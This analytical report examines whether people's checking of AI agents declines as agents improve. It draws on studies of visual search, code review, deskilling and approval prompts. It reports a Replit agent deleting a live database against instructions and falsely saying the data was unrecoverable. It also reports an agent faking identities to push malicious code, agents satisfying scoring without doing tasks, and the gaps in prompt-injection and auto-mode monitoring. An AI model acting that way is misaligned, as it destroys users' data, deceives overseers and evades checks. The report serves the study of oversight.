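This experiment can't show whether people catch less as an agent improves, because the agent's first attempt was wrong on four of the six tasks for every participant. It does show that people may catch few errors to begin with. If they catch only 39% of silent errors, an agent that makes 40% fewer of them would leave slightly fewer uncaught errors per task even if nobody checked its work.

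### Rare targets in visual search

To see whether the catch rate falls with the error rate, researchers have to vary how often errors occur. The 1993 monitoring experiment did this and found no significant difference. Psychologists have studied the question far more thoroughly in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported that people miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare. Researchers now call this the low-prevalence effect.

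Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe miss rates rising from 10% to 30–40% or more when experimenters make targets rarer and change nothing else. Their meta-analysis combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared how people searched when targets appeared on 40–60% of trials with how they searched when targets appeared on 1–30%, most often 2–5%.

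The meta-analysis strongly suggests that people miss rare targets because they demand more evidence before reporting one, rather than because they become worse at telling targets from harmless objects. The amount of evidence they demanded rose sharply when targets were rare (*g* = −1.80, where a negative figure means more reluctance to report a target), while their ability to tell targets from harmless objects did not change significantly. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so selective publication may have inflated the average.

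Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in trained radiologists and US airport screeners, and calls the effect stubborn. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Rarity can't explain all of those misses, since tumours and hidden weapons are hard to see even when they are common.

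Although the miss rate rises fourfold as targets become rarer, the total number of misses falls, so checking falls more slowly than errors do. Someone who misses 10% of targets when half the images contain one misses five targets per 100 images. Someone who misses 40% when a tenth of the images contain one misses four. If only 2% of images contain a target, a 40% miss rate leaves fewer than one missed target per 100 images.

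We can't infer much from these comparisons about a drop from 10% to 2%, the one that matters for Ruth, because the meta-analysis always compared rare targets with targets that appeared about half the time. Caruso and colleagues found that shifts in behaviour increased roughly linearly with the gap in prevalence. If that holds at low prevalence, a drop of eight points would change people's behaviour much less than a drop of forty-five.

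How far the effect applies to reviewing AI work is also uncertain, though in one respect it fits better than the older research on vigilance. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments soon disappeared, whereas a scan stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. An invoice being checked for AI errors also stays in view until the reviewer moves on.

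But a baggage screener knows what a gun looks like, while Ruth has to work out what could be wrong with an invoice before she can look for it. The programmers who missed silent defects often had no evidence of a defect, so demanding less evidence wouldn't have helped them.

Another difference is that Ruth seldom learns whether she was right about a particular invoice. The low-prevalence effect was larger in experiments that told people after every image whether they had been right, and in several recent studies it appeared only when people received feedback. When targets are rare, people who get this feedback mostly learn that there was nothing to find, so they expect even more strongly to find nothing next time. Experiments with constant feedback therefore probably overstate how much Ruth would relax.

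The programmers in the coding experiment did better after seeing their results, but they had learned that defects were common. If a monthly report showed Ruth that 98 of her 100 invoices were fine, she could easily become less careful.

### Habit and interference

Most of these experiments last an hour or so, whereas Ruth uses her agent for months. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared versions of a chatbot that gave people instructions, answers or both. In a later essay, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), Spatola reports that people relied increasingly on assistance designed for immediate efficiency, especially direct answers. When the system gave wrong guidance, this reliance made them less able to detect even obvious errors.

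Losing the obvious errors matters because those are the ones people normally catch. In the example of the ten wrong invoices, every error Ruth caught was among the six obvious ones. But the essay gives no figures, so we can't tell whether the extra misses would outweigh an improvement in accuracy. Spatola also links reliance to the form of the assistance, so Ruth's catch rate could be quite different with two equally accurate agents if one gives her a finished answer and the other helps her work it out.

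The clearest case of effort falling faster than errors is still Dell'Acqua's experiment, in which recruiters with the better AI assessed applications less accurately than those with the worse one. His model predicts this can happen because people have less incentive to pay attention as the AI improves. The result fits the limit derived above as long as the better AI still made enough mistakes for the recruiters' effort to matter. If the better AI alone had been more accurate than the recruiters who used the worse one, less effort could not have made its users less accurate than those recruiters.

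People can also make results worse by intervening too much, as supporters of the first view point out. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* reports that people and AI together often do worse than the AI alone. It cites *Why Highly Reliable Decision Support Systems Often Lead to Suboptimal Performance*, a 2025 paper by Tobias Rieger, Linda Onnasch, Eileen Roesler and Dietrich Manzey in an IEEE journal. In-Mind mostly blames people for overriding correct advice, rather than for complacency, because they want to contribute, underestimate the system and trust human judgement more. Someone legally responsible for a decision may also feel that merely approving the AI's answer is wrong.

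Reduced checking is less likely to do harm when the checker also spoils correct answers. If Ruth loses interest in checking, the firm loses her corrections but also avoids her mistakes. If she spoils 5% of the agent's correct answers, as in the earlier example, 8.5% of invoices go out wrong when the agent's error rate is 10%. An unchecked agent would then do better with any error rate below 8.5%, instead of below 4%.

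### Code review when output doubles

In a workplace, better AI can also weaken checking by producing more work than people have time to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked them to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before someone merges them into the product. By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90% of them to AI.

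The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. Review changed accordingly:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If these shares and the volume figures cover roughly the same periods, people commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before. But the total number of pull requests grew much faster, and the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

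The per-task condition gives an idea of how much harm thinner review could have done. Suppose a review catches every error if the reviewer writes a comment and none otherwise. The share of errors that people miss would rise from 61% to 79%, and the error rate would have to fall by 23% to offset this. If approvals without comment also caught every error, the missed share would rise from 11% to 32%, and the error rate would have to fall by about two-thirds. The potential harm therefore depends heavily on whether people who approved without comment had read the code. Automated reviewers may also have caught some of the errors that people missed.

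Other evidence on how much review has declined is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, in which about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use received a human review. The rate for AI pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a fairly small number of prolific people account for it. Review was much rarer for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", who apparently run many agents at once. In repositories active throughout the period, the review rate for their pull requests was already only about 50% in early 2024, before they had such tools, and later fell to about 40%.

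In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without explicit review. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the typical project merged almost nothing without review, whether people or agents wrote it, and that agents' work was being merged unreviewed less often over time. The second paper counted each project equally so that the largest ones wouldn't dominate. The findings could both be right if a minority of busy projects account for most of the unreviewed pull requests.

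Projects that skip reviews seem to choose which ones to skip. Those in *3100 Opinions* merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. That looks more like a sensible use of limited time than complacency. Fast approval doesn't prove carelessness either. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that agents' pull requests merge faster than people's, but that those from four of the five agents studied also receive more comments on average.

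### What flat revert rates leave open

If thinner review had let through many more errors, we would expect developers to have undone more changes. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reverted earlier work declined slightly. The share that developers merged was fairly stable, falling from 91% to 85%. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't claim that quality stayed the same.

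A revert happens only when somebody notices an error and decides to undo the whole change. Suppose 4% of merged changes contain an uncaught error, and developers later notice and revert half of those, for a revert rate of 2%. If the share with errors doubles to 8%, but busier developers who know the code less well notice and revert only a quarter of them, the revert rate is still 2%. Silent errors are the most likely to build up this way, and the programmers who missed them in the laboratory felt confident in the code.

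The merge rate is even weaker evidence, because lenient reviewers also merge most of what they see. The share of work that is reverted can also stay stable or fall while the total rises. Reverts per developer grew 1.4-fold, even though reverted work made up a smaller part of everything developers produced.

Developers often repair a mistake with a new change instead of reverting the old one. Pull requests that fixed bugs grew 2.6-fold per developer, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these fixed old defects or new ones in AI-written code. They found that after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within two weeks than to open a new feature. But they had no data linking fixes to the files that had changed, and they would have missed defects that took longer than two weeks to surface.

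Revert rates would also stay flat if the agents had improved, or if automated reviewers had caught most of the defects people no longer looked for. The company could test this by asking experienced engineers to examine a random sample of merged changes from before and after the rise in output, without telling them which period each change came from. If the later changes had more defects on average, checking would have fallen faster than errors did.

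## Whether the remaining errors cost more

Counting reverted changes gives every error the same weight, whether it misplaced a button or deleted the customer list. The total harm also depends on how much each uncaught error costs. In Ruth's example, that cost rose from $100 to $300 because she let the agent handle larger payments. It could also rise if the agent takes more steps before anyone checks its work, if it takes irreversible actions, or if Ruth has forgotten how to do the job and needs longer to fix the error.

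### More valuable tasks

The best evidence that people are handing over more valuable work is Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Anthropic used real job postings to estimate what the work in each session would have cost on a freelance marketplace. The average estimate was 27% higher in April 2026 than in October 2025. It rose by 43% for sessions spent building software, 34% for operating it and 32% for fixing it. All three increases are above the overall 27%, so either other kinds of work gained less or people moved towards cheaper kinds of work.

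Anthropic calls these prices coarse and uses them mainly to compare tasks over time. The analysis also leaves out agents that run without a person in the session, and their work may have quite a different value.

Even an exact price for a task would not measure how much damage an error could do. A freelancer might charge $40 for a script that removes duplicate customers and $2,000 for a new website design, but a mistake in the script could delete real customers' records, while a mistake in the design might only make the site ugly. If the damage per error did rise in line with prices, a 27% increase would cancel out a 21% fall in uncaught errors, for example from 4 per 100 tasks to just over 3. That increase could therefore offset a small improvement in accuracy, but not a large one. Success rates in Claude Code rose over the same months, although Anthropic doesn't say by how much.

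### Longer chains of action

Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right with probability *r*, and a single wrong step spoils the job. If mistakes at different steps are unrelated, the chance that all *n* steps succeed is *r*ⁿ.

| Steps in the job | 99% reliable per step | 99.9% reliable per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | Almost never | 37% |

An agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes per step can therefore do a job ten times as long with about the same chance of success. If Ruth responds by giving it jobs that long, about the same share of them will fail, and each failure will spoil ten times as much work.

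Coding agents already work in fairly long chains. According to Anthropic, a typical Claude Code session has about four turns. At the average of about 10 actions per turn, that makes about 40 actions. If each action were 99% reliable, all 40 would succeed 67% of the time. A single instruction sometimes sets off more than 100 actions. The chains also get longer as people delegate more. Claude Code took about eight actions per turn when the user made most of the execution decisions, but about 16 when Claude Code made most of the planning decisions.

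The formula underestimates how often agents finish a job when they can notice and repair their own mistakes. A coding agent, for example, can run its code, read the error message and try again. If it repairs nine out of ten wrong steps, its reliability per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. But the formula also leaves out how much damage an unrepaired mistake does. If Ruth's agent saves the wrong bank details at step 3 and then pays that supplier 50 times, the firm has 50 payments to recover from what the formula counts as one failed job.

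METR measures how AI agents' reliability falls as tasks get longer. It times human experts on over a hundred software tasks and fits a curve that predicts how often an agent will succeed at tasks of each length. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it should succeed 80% of the time. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, a slightly older model, as about 12 hours.

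The 80% horizon has grown at nearly the same rate as the 50% horizon, so the ratio between them has stayed roughly constant. Suppose the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would then have an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours, and the same curve would put its 99% horizon at about three and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because they would require many more tasks and would depend heavily on the choice of method. The three and a half minutes is therefore not an estimate for any real model, but it shows how short tasks may have to be when people demand high reliability.

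People who always choose tasks at a model's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, will see one in five fail, however good the model becomes. When the horizon doubles, the failed tasks are twice as long. Rising capability reduces the share of failures only if people give the better model tasks shorter than its new horizon.

Failures aren't spread evenly. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who learned which tasks fall into each group could avoid many failures. But failures can also look like successes, and in an office these would go unnoticed. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent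 successes illegitimate because the agent had satisfied the scoring without properly doing the task.

### Actions that nobody can undo

A mistake does less harm if someone can reverse it. Anthropic's February 2026 study used Claude to assess a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's API. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to take an irreversible action, such as sending an email to a customer, and 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.

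These figures are less reassuring than they look because they count actions rather than jobs. If an agent makes 124 changes to a price quote and then emails it to the customer, only one action in 125, or 0.8%, is irreversible, but every job ends with an action the agent can't undo. The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many small file edits, since each edit counts as a call, and software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls.

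The figures also don't show whether the safeguards cover the irreversible actions. The sample contained about 8,000 apparently irreversible calls and about 200,000 calls from agents with no visible safeguard, but Anthropic doesn't report how many calls were in both groups. Like Anthropic's other estimates of human involvement, the 80% is an upper bound on direct human oversight, though customers may have reviewed some of the work later, where Anthropic couldn't see it.

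Anthropic warns that its averages can hide risky uses. For example, suppose an agent makes 1,000 uncaught errors. Of these, 992 cost $10 each to fix, and the other eight are irreversible and cost $50,000 each. The total is $409,920, or about $410 per error, and the eight irreversible errors account for 98% of it. Someone who examined 100 of the errors at random would have a 43% chance of seeing none of the eight and concluding that the agent's errors cost $10 each.

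If a new version of the agent makes half as many $10 errors but just as many irreversible ones, the number of errors falls by half, while the loss falls by only 1%. The average cost per error nearly doubles, to about $800, although no kind of error has become more expensive. The remaining errors can therefore cost more on average simply because the cheap ones disappear first. It is unclear whether real improvements follow this pattern, because neither of Anthropic's studies followed the work far enough to record what each error cost.

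Some irreversible actions carry little risk. Claude also rated the risk of each call from 1 to 10, and automatic meeting reminders averaged 1.7, even though they can't be unsent. Installing fixes in live web applications scored 3.6, and retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4. Planting hidden code that steals access keys scored highest, at 6.0, but Anthropic expects that many of the riskiest calls were security tests.

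### Two deleted databases

Whether a person can undo an action also depends on backups and on what the agent can access. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application and had delegated almost all the programming to an agent from Replit, a company whose service builds and hosts software from users' descriptions. By his account on X, he told the agent to make no further changes without his permission, but it then ran a command that deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent reported that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

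Lemkin's ban on changes was only an instruction in the conversation, and the agent could still alter live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate the databases that agents use during development from live ones.

Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course community DataTalks.Club, described a similar loss in March 2026. He was using Claude Code to move another, smaller website to Amazon's cloud, and let it run Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems from a written description. While clearing up duplicates, the agent ran Terraform's command for deleting everything, using a file that also described the live course platform. The command deleted the automatic backups and about two and a half years of students' submissions. Amazon found a surviving copy and restored the data about a day later. Grigorev wrote that he had relied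 too heavily on the agent for these commands. Nobody had checked the list of what Terraform was about to delete, and he now reviews such lists and runs deletions himself.

Two well-publicised accidents can't show how often this happens, and programmers deleted live databases by mistake long before they had agents. But in both cases the possible loss depended on what the agent had access to, not on the size of the job. A freelancer would have charged little to move Grigorev's small website, so the kind of estimate Anthropic used would have given the task a low value. A more accurate agent would make such mistakes less often, but with the same access, each one would do just as much damage.

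### People who can no longer take over

Errors also do more harm if the people who have to correct them are out of practice. Bainbridge predicted this for plant operators who rarely had to step in. The best-known evidence involving AI comes from colonoscopy, which doctors use to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting growths during colonoscopies. The centres then switched it on or off according to the date, so doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies from roughly the three months before and the three months after the system arrived. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years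 of experience on average.

Before the system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 unassisted examinations (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed almost the same at about six per 100 examinations, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial change.

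The AI may not have caused the drop. The centres performed more examinations in the second period (1,382, including those with AI) than in the first (795), mainly because Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that busier doctors may have been rushed or tired. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which could partly reflect an unusually good first period.

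Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. If they had got used to waiting for the system to mark a growth, they could probably recover faster than if they had forgotten what to look for. But a patient examined on a day without AI would be worse off either way.

Other medical evidence is limited and mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* cites a prospective trial in which doctors' skills neither improved nor declined. It is therefore too early to say that AI makes experienced doctors worse at working without it.

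There is stronger evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a programming library that was new to all of them. They randomly assigned participants to work with or without an AI assistant, then quizzed them on Trio without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which is about 15% of the available points, although the paper reports a 17% difference. The AI group finished slightly faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The largest gap was in questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill people most need when checking an agent's work. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and so got more practice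 fixing them.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The four participants who had it write everything finished fastest but were among those with low scores, while those who asked it to explain concepts generally did well. These groups had only two to seven members each. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions.

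In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, software engineer Sean Goedecke accepts that people learn less when AI does the work, but disputes the finding on speed. Half of the AI group retyped at least some of the assistant's code instead of pasting it, and by his estimate the others were 25% faster. He adds that faster workers may learn more overall. Someone who learns only 75% as much from each task would make up the difference by completing a third more tasks, although he suspects there is no real substitute for working through the code by hand.

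Goedecke also objects that the assistant ran on GPT-4o, which was already dated. A newer model might have saved more time, but participants probably wouldn't have learned more from it, since GPT-4o could already write correct code for both tasks. The more serious weakness is that participants received a flat fee and had no reason to learn Trio for later use. Someone who expected to maintain the code for a year might have read it more carefully.

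AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who studied with AI did better on a test than those who studied without it, and they kept a smaller advantage a week later. A single study session without AI raised scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI added roughly a quarter of that. Some students broke the rules during the first test, but an advantage remained when the researchers excluded them.

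The review *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI improved people's immediate performance but made them worse when they later worked alone (*d* ≈ −0.42, a moderate effect). The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) studied 10,419 users of a competitive programming site and found that signs of practising with AI were associated with slower improvement in most users, but not in those who had qualified for elite contests. Both patterns fit the idea that AI harms learning when it replaces practice, although people who ask for solutions may also be less interested in learning.

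Almost none of this research follows people at work for long. De Jong (2026) notes in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that most studies of AI-assisted decisions last a single session, so they can't show how months of use affect independent judgement.

Claude Code sessions suggest how a loss of knowledge might make errors harder to fix. Anthropic found that, among sessions where something clearly went wrong, 15% of experts' sessions still ended in verified success, compared with 4% of novices'. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions without producing any code, while everyone else abandoned 5% to 7%. If Ruth leaves the accounts to the agent for so long that she forgets how to reconcile them, she may be in a novice's position when it gets stuck. The firm may then have to pay an accountant to fix something she could once have fixed in an hour.

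### The costly errors that better systems prevent

People also make serious mistakes, and a better system may prevent some of them. *Colorectal Cancer*, a broad review of the disease, cites a meta-analysis of 28 randomised trials of AI-assisted colonoscopy with 23,861 participants. AI assistance increased the share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma by 20% in relative terms, and reduced the share of adenomas they missed by 55%. A missed adenoma may go unnoticed until it shows up as cancer years later, so preventing even a few misses could matter more than a modest loss of unassisted skill.

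Whether these gains outweigh the possible loss of skill depends on which detection rate AI improves. If AI raises the original Polish rate of 28.4% by a fifth, the assisted rate is 34.1%. Even if unassisted detection then falls to 22.4%, doctors find adenomas in more patients overall than before, as long as they use AI in slightly more than half of their examinations. But if AI instead adds a fifth to the reduced rate of 22.4%, the assisted rate is only 26.9%, and patients were better off before the system was introduced.

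The Polish figures are closer to the second case. With AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, more than without it in the same months but no more than before they started using AI. Budzyń and colleagues therefore suggest that some of the randomised trials may have overstated the benefit, because the doctors in them were already used to AI and did worse than normal without it. However, the before-and-after comparison is uncertain because patients and workload also changed, whereas the trials compared similar patients over the same period.

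AI-assisted colonoscopy finds more adenomas, but no randomised trial has yet shown that it reduces cancer cases or deaths. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, many of the extra adenomas are tiny, and AI also leads doctors to remove 11% to 39% more harmless growths, which adds some risk and cost.

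## Whether approving every action catches mistakes

Someone who read the list of what Terraform was about to delete could have saved Grigorev's course platform. Approval prompts give people a chance to stop mistakes like this before they happen. Claude Code's manual mode shows a prompt before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Prompts should help most with irreversible actions, because a later check can't undo the damage.

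An approval prompt is also stronger than an instruction like Lemkin's, because the software blocks the agent until the person answers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) mentions a safety researcher who told her agent to "confirm before acting" and then couldn't stop it from deleting messages in her inbox.

Human approval sometimes prevents serious harm. *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown* (Neely, 2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. The agent created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving the change, but a human reviewer caught it. That reviewer was judging a stranger's code, though, and people may be less suspicious of a request from their own agent.

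Approval prompts also establish who is responsible. If Ruth approves every payment, the owner of the firm knows whom to ask about a wrong one, but this reduces harm only if Ruth refuses the wrong payments. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the consultant Dan Leiva argues that companies should name the person responsible for a decision and let that person object without penalty. Otherwise, he says, keeping a human in the loop is like asking people to sign a form that no one reads.

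### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the most direct test of whether people refuse an agent's actions when asked to approve them. In auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions instead of the user and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Anthropic wanted to know whether this was at least as safe as asking people.

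A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

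The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table shows that the testers would have added little as a second check. Requiring approval from both auto mode and the tester would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers were also less likely to refuse the commands auto mode missed (5%) than those it caught (15%).

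Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise. Anthropic concludes that people do worse as sessions get longer. That is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor timed the swap at random. If it didn't, testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts before the swap. Fatigue also can't fully explain the approvals, because about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session.

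### How far to trust the result

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little reason to care what happened, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do any harm. Working programmers say they are less careful in such conditions. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects.

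People guarding a live database would therefore probably refuse more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. But even if they refused four times that percentage, or about 54%, they would approve almost half.

It is also unclear how many testers could tell what the commands did. Anthropic's article calls them professional testers, but its chart caption, reproduced in Willison (2026), *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, calls them developers. Someone who has trouble reading shell commands could miss a dangerous one even while paying full attention.

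Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it sells a product that does more work when people interrupt it less. It published the experiment on August 7 in an article announcing that auto mode would become the default for most plans a week later. The article doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions. Without that figure, readers can't judge how useful the check is, since blocking every command would also catch all the dangerous ones.

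Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from real projects that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This difference is harder to interpret because people chose their own mode and may have used each for different work.

The percentages also depend on how many sessions the systems flagged. Suppose people run 1,000 sessions in each mode, and the systems flag 100 of the manual ones and 260 of the automatic ones. About six sessions in each mode would then involve serious harm, so the two modes would be equally safe even though their percentages differ.

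Willison, a software developer who writes independently about AI, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. But he points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. In a test Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its latest models in auto mode.

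Willison imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests, using a malicious tool that steals data. The command looks like ordinary preparation, so he doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it, and a person reading the prompt would also struggle to catch it. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

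### A test without a company behind it

In Yan's independently funded experiment, people were far more willing to refuse actions. The experiment had 113 US residents from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the tasks participants had assigned. The other seven, such as buying $12 travel insurance or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks.

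Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. Their task was easier than the testers' because more than a third of the actions were unrequested, the prompts described each action in plain language, and participants had no coding to do at the same time. Research on visual search and cockpit gauges showed that people catch more when targets are common and nothing else competes for their attention.

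Some of the approvals weren't mistakes, either. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, which most travellers wouldn't mind, but only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling. Yan counted both actions as going beyond the task, so the 59.6% reflects what people wanted as well as what they noticed.

For a second group, a model automatically allowed eight routine actions, and participants reviewed the other ten, which included all seven unrequested ones. This group approved 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw every prompt. Seeing fewer prompts did not make people noticeably stricter, but the study took only about 11 minutes on average, so participants had little time to tire of prompts.

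A third group set their own rules beforehand for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose to allow, forbid or be asked about each kind of action, and they chose to be asked in 81% of cases. They then let through about 60% of the unrequested actions, mostly by approving them when asked.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in everyday use, which suggests that many are clicking by reflex. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

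A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of commands, which would be very hard to distinguish in a company's usage data from the 100% of someone who approves everything. The testers' 13.6% is much more informative, because the vendor knew which command they should have refused.

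The comparison with plans has a similar weakness. A user may reject a safe plan because she wants a different feature or a simpler design, while there is usually less to dislike about a command to list files. Still, the 39% shows that people who approve nearly every command will reject other requests.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported a lower approval rate, 93%, in March 2026. Refusals therefore fell from 7% to 3% in under five months. This could have happened because the agent made fewer bad requests and people were still checking sensibly, because people had stopped reading the requests, or because the mix of people still using manual approval had changed.

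Programmers' own accounts suggest that they check selectively. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they paid closer attention to requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% to unexpected ones. If programmers really do look more closely at these requests, they can skim hundreds of harmless ones without much risk.

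Selective checking works only if people can recognise the risky requests at a glance. Most commercial agents show only the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a Python setup script, which looks routine but permits whatever code the script contains. Ruth would have the same problem if her agent asked, "Pay invoice 4471?", because the prompt would look the same whether or not she had already paid it.

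Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be chance. But developers who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve several of the riskier kinds of action without close review.

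Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more requests without reviewing them closely, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards.

Someone who checks each action carefully can still miss a problem that develops over many steps. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) argues that a series of individually reasonable approvals can add up to a disaster. Ruth might approve a new supplier, then a change to its bank details, then five small payments, and only the whole sequence would look like fraud.

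### Turning the prompts off

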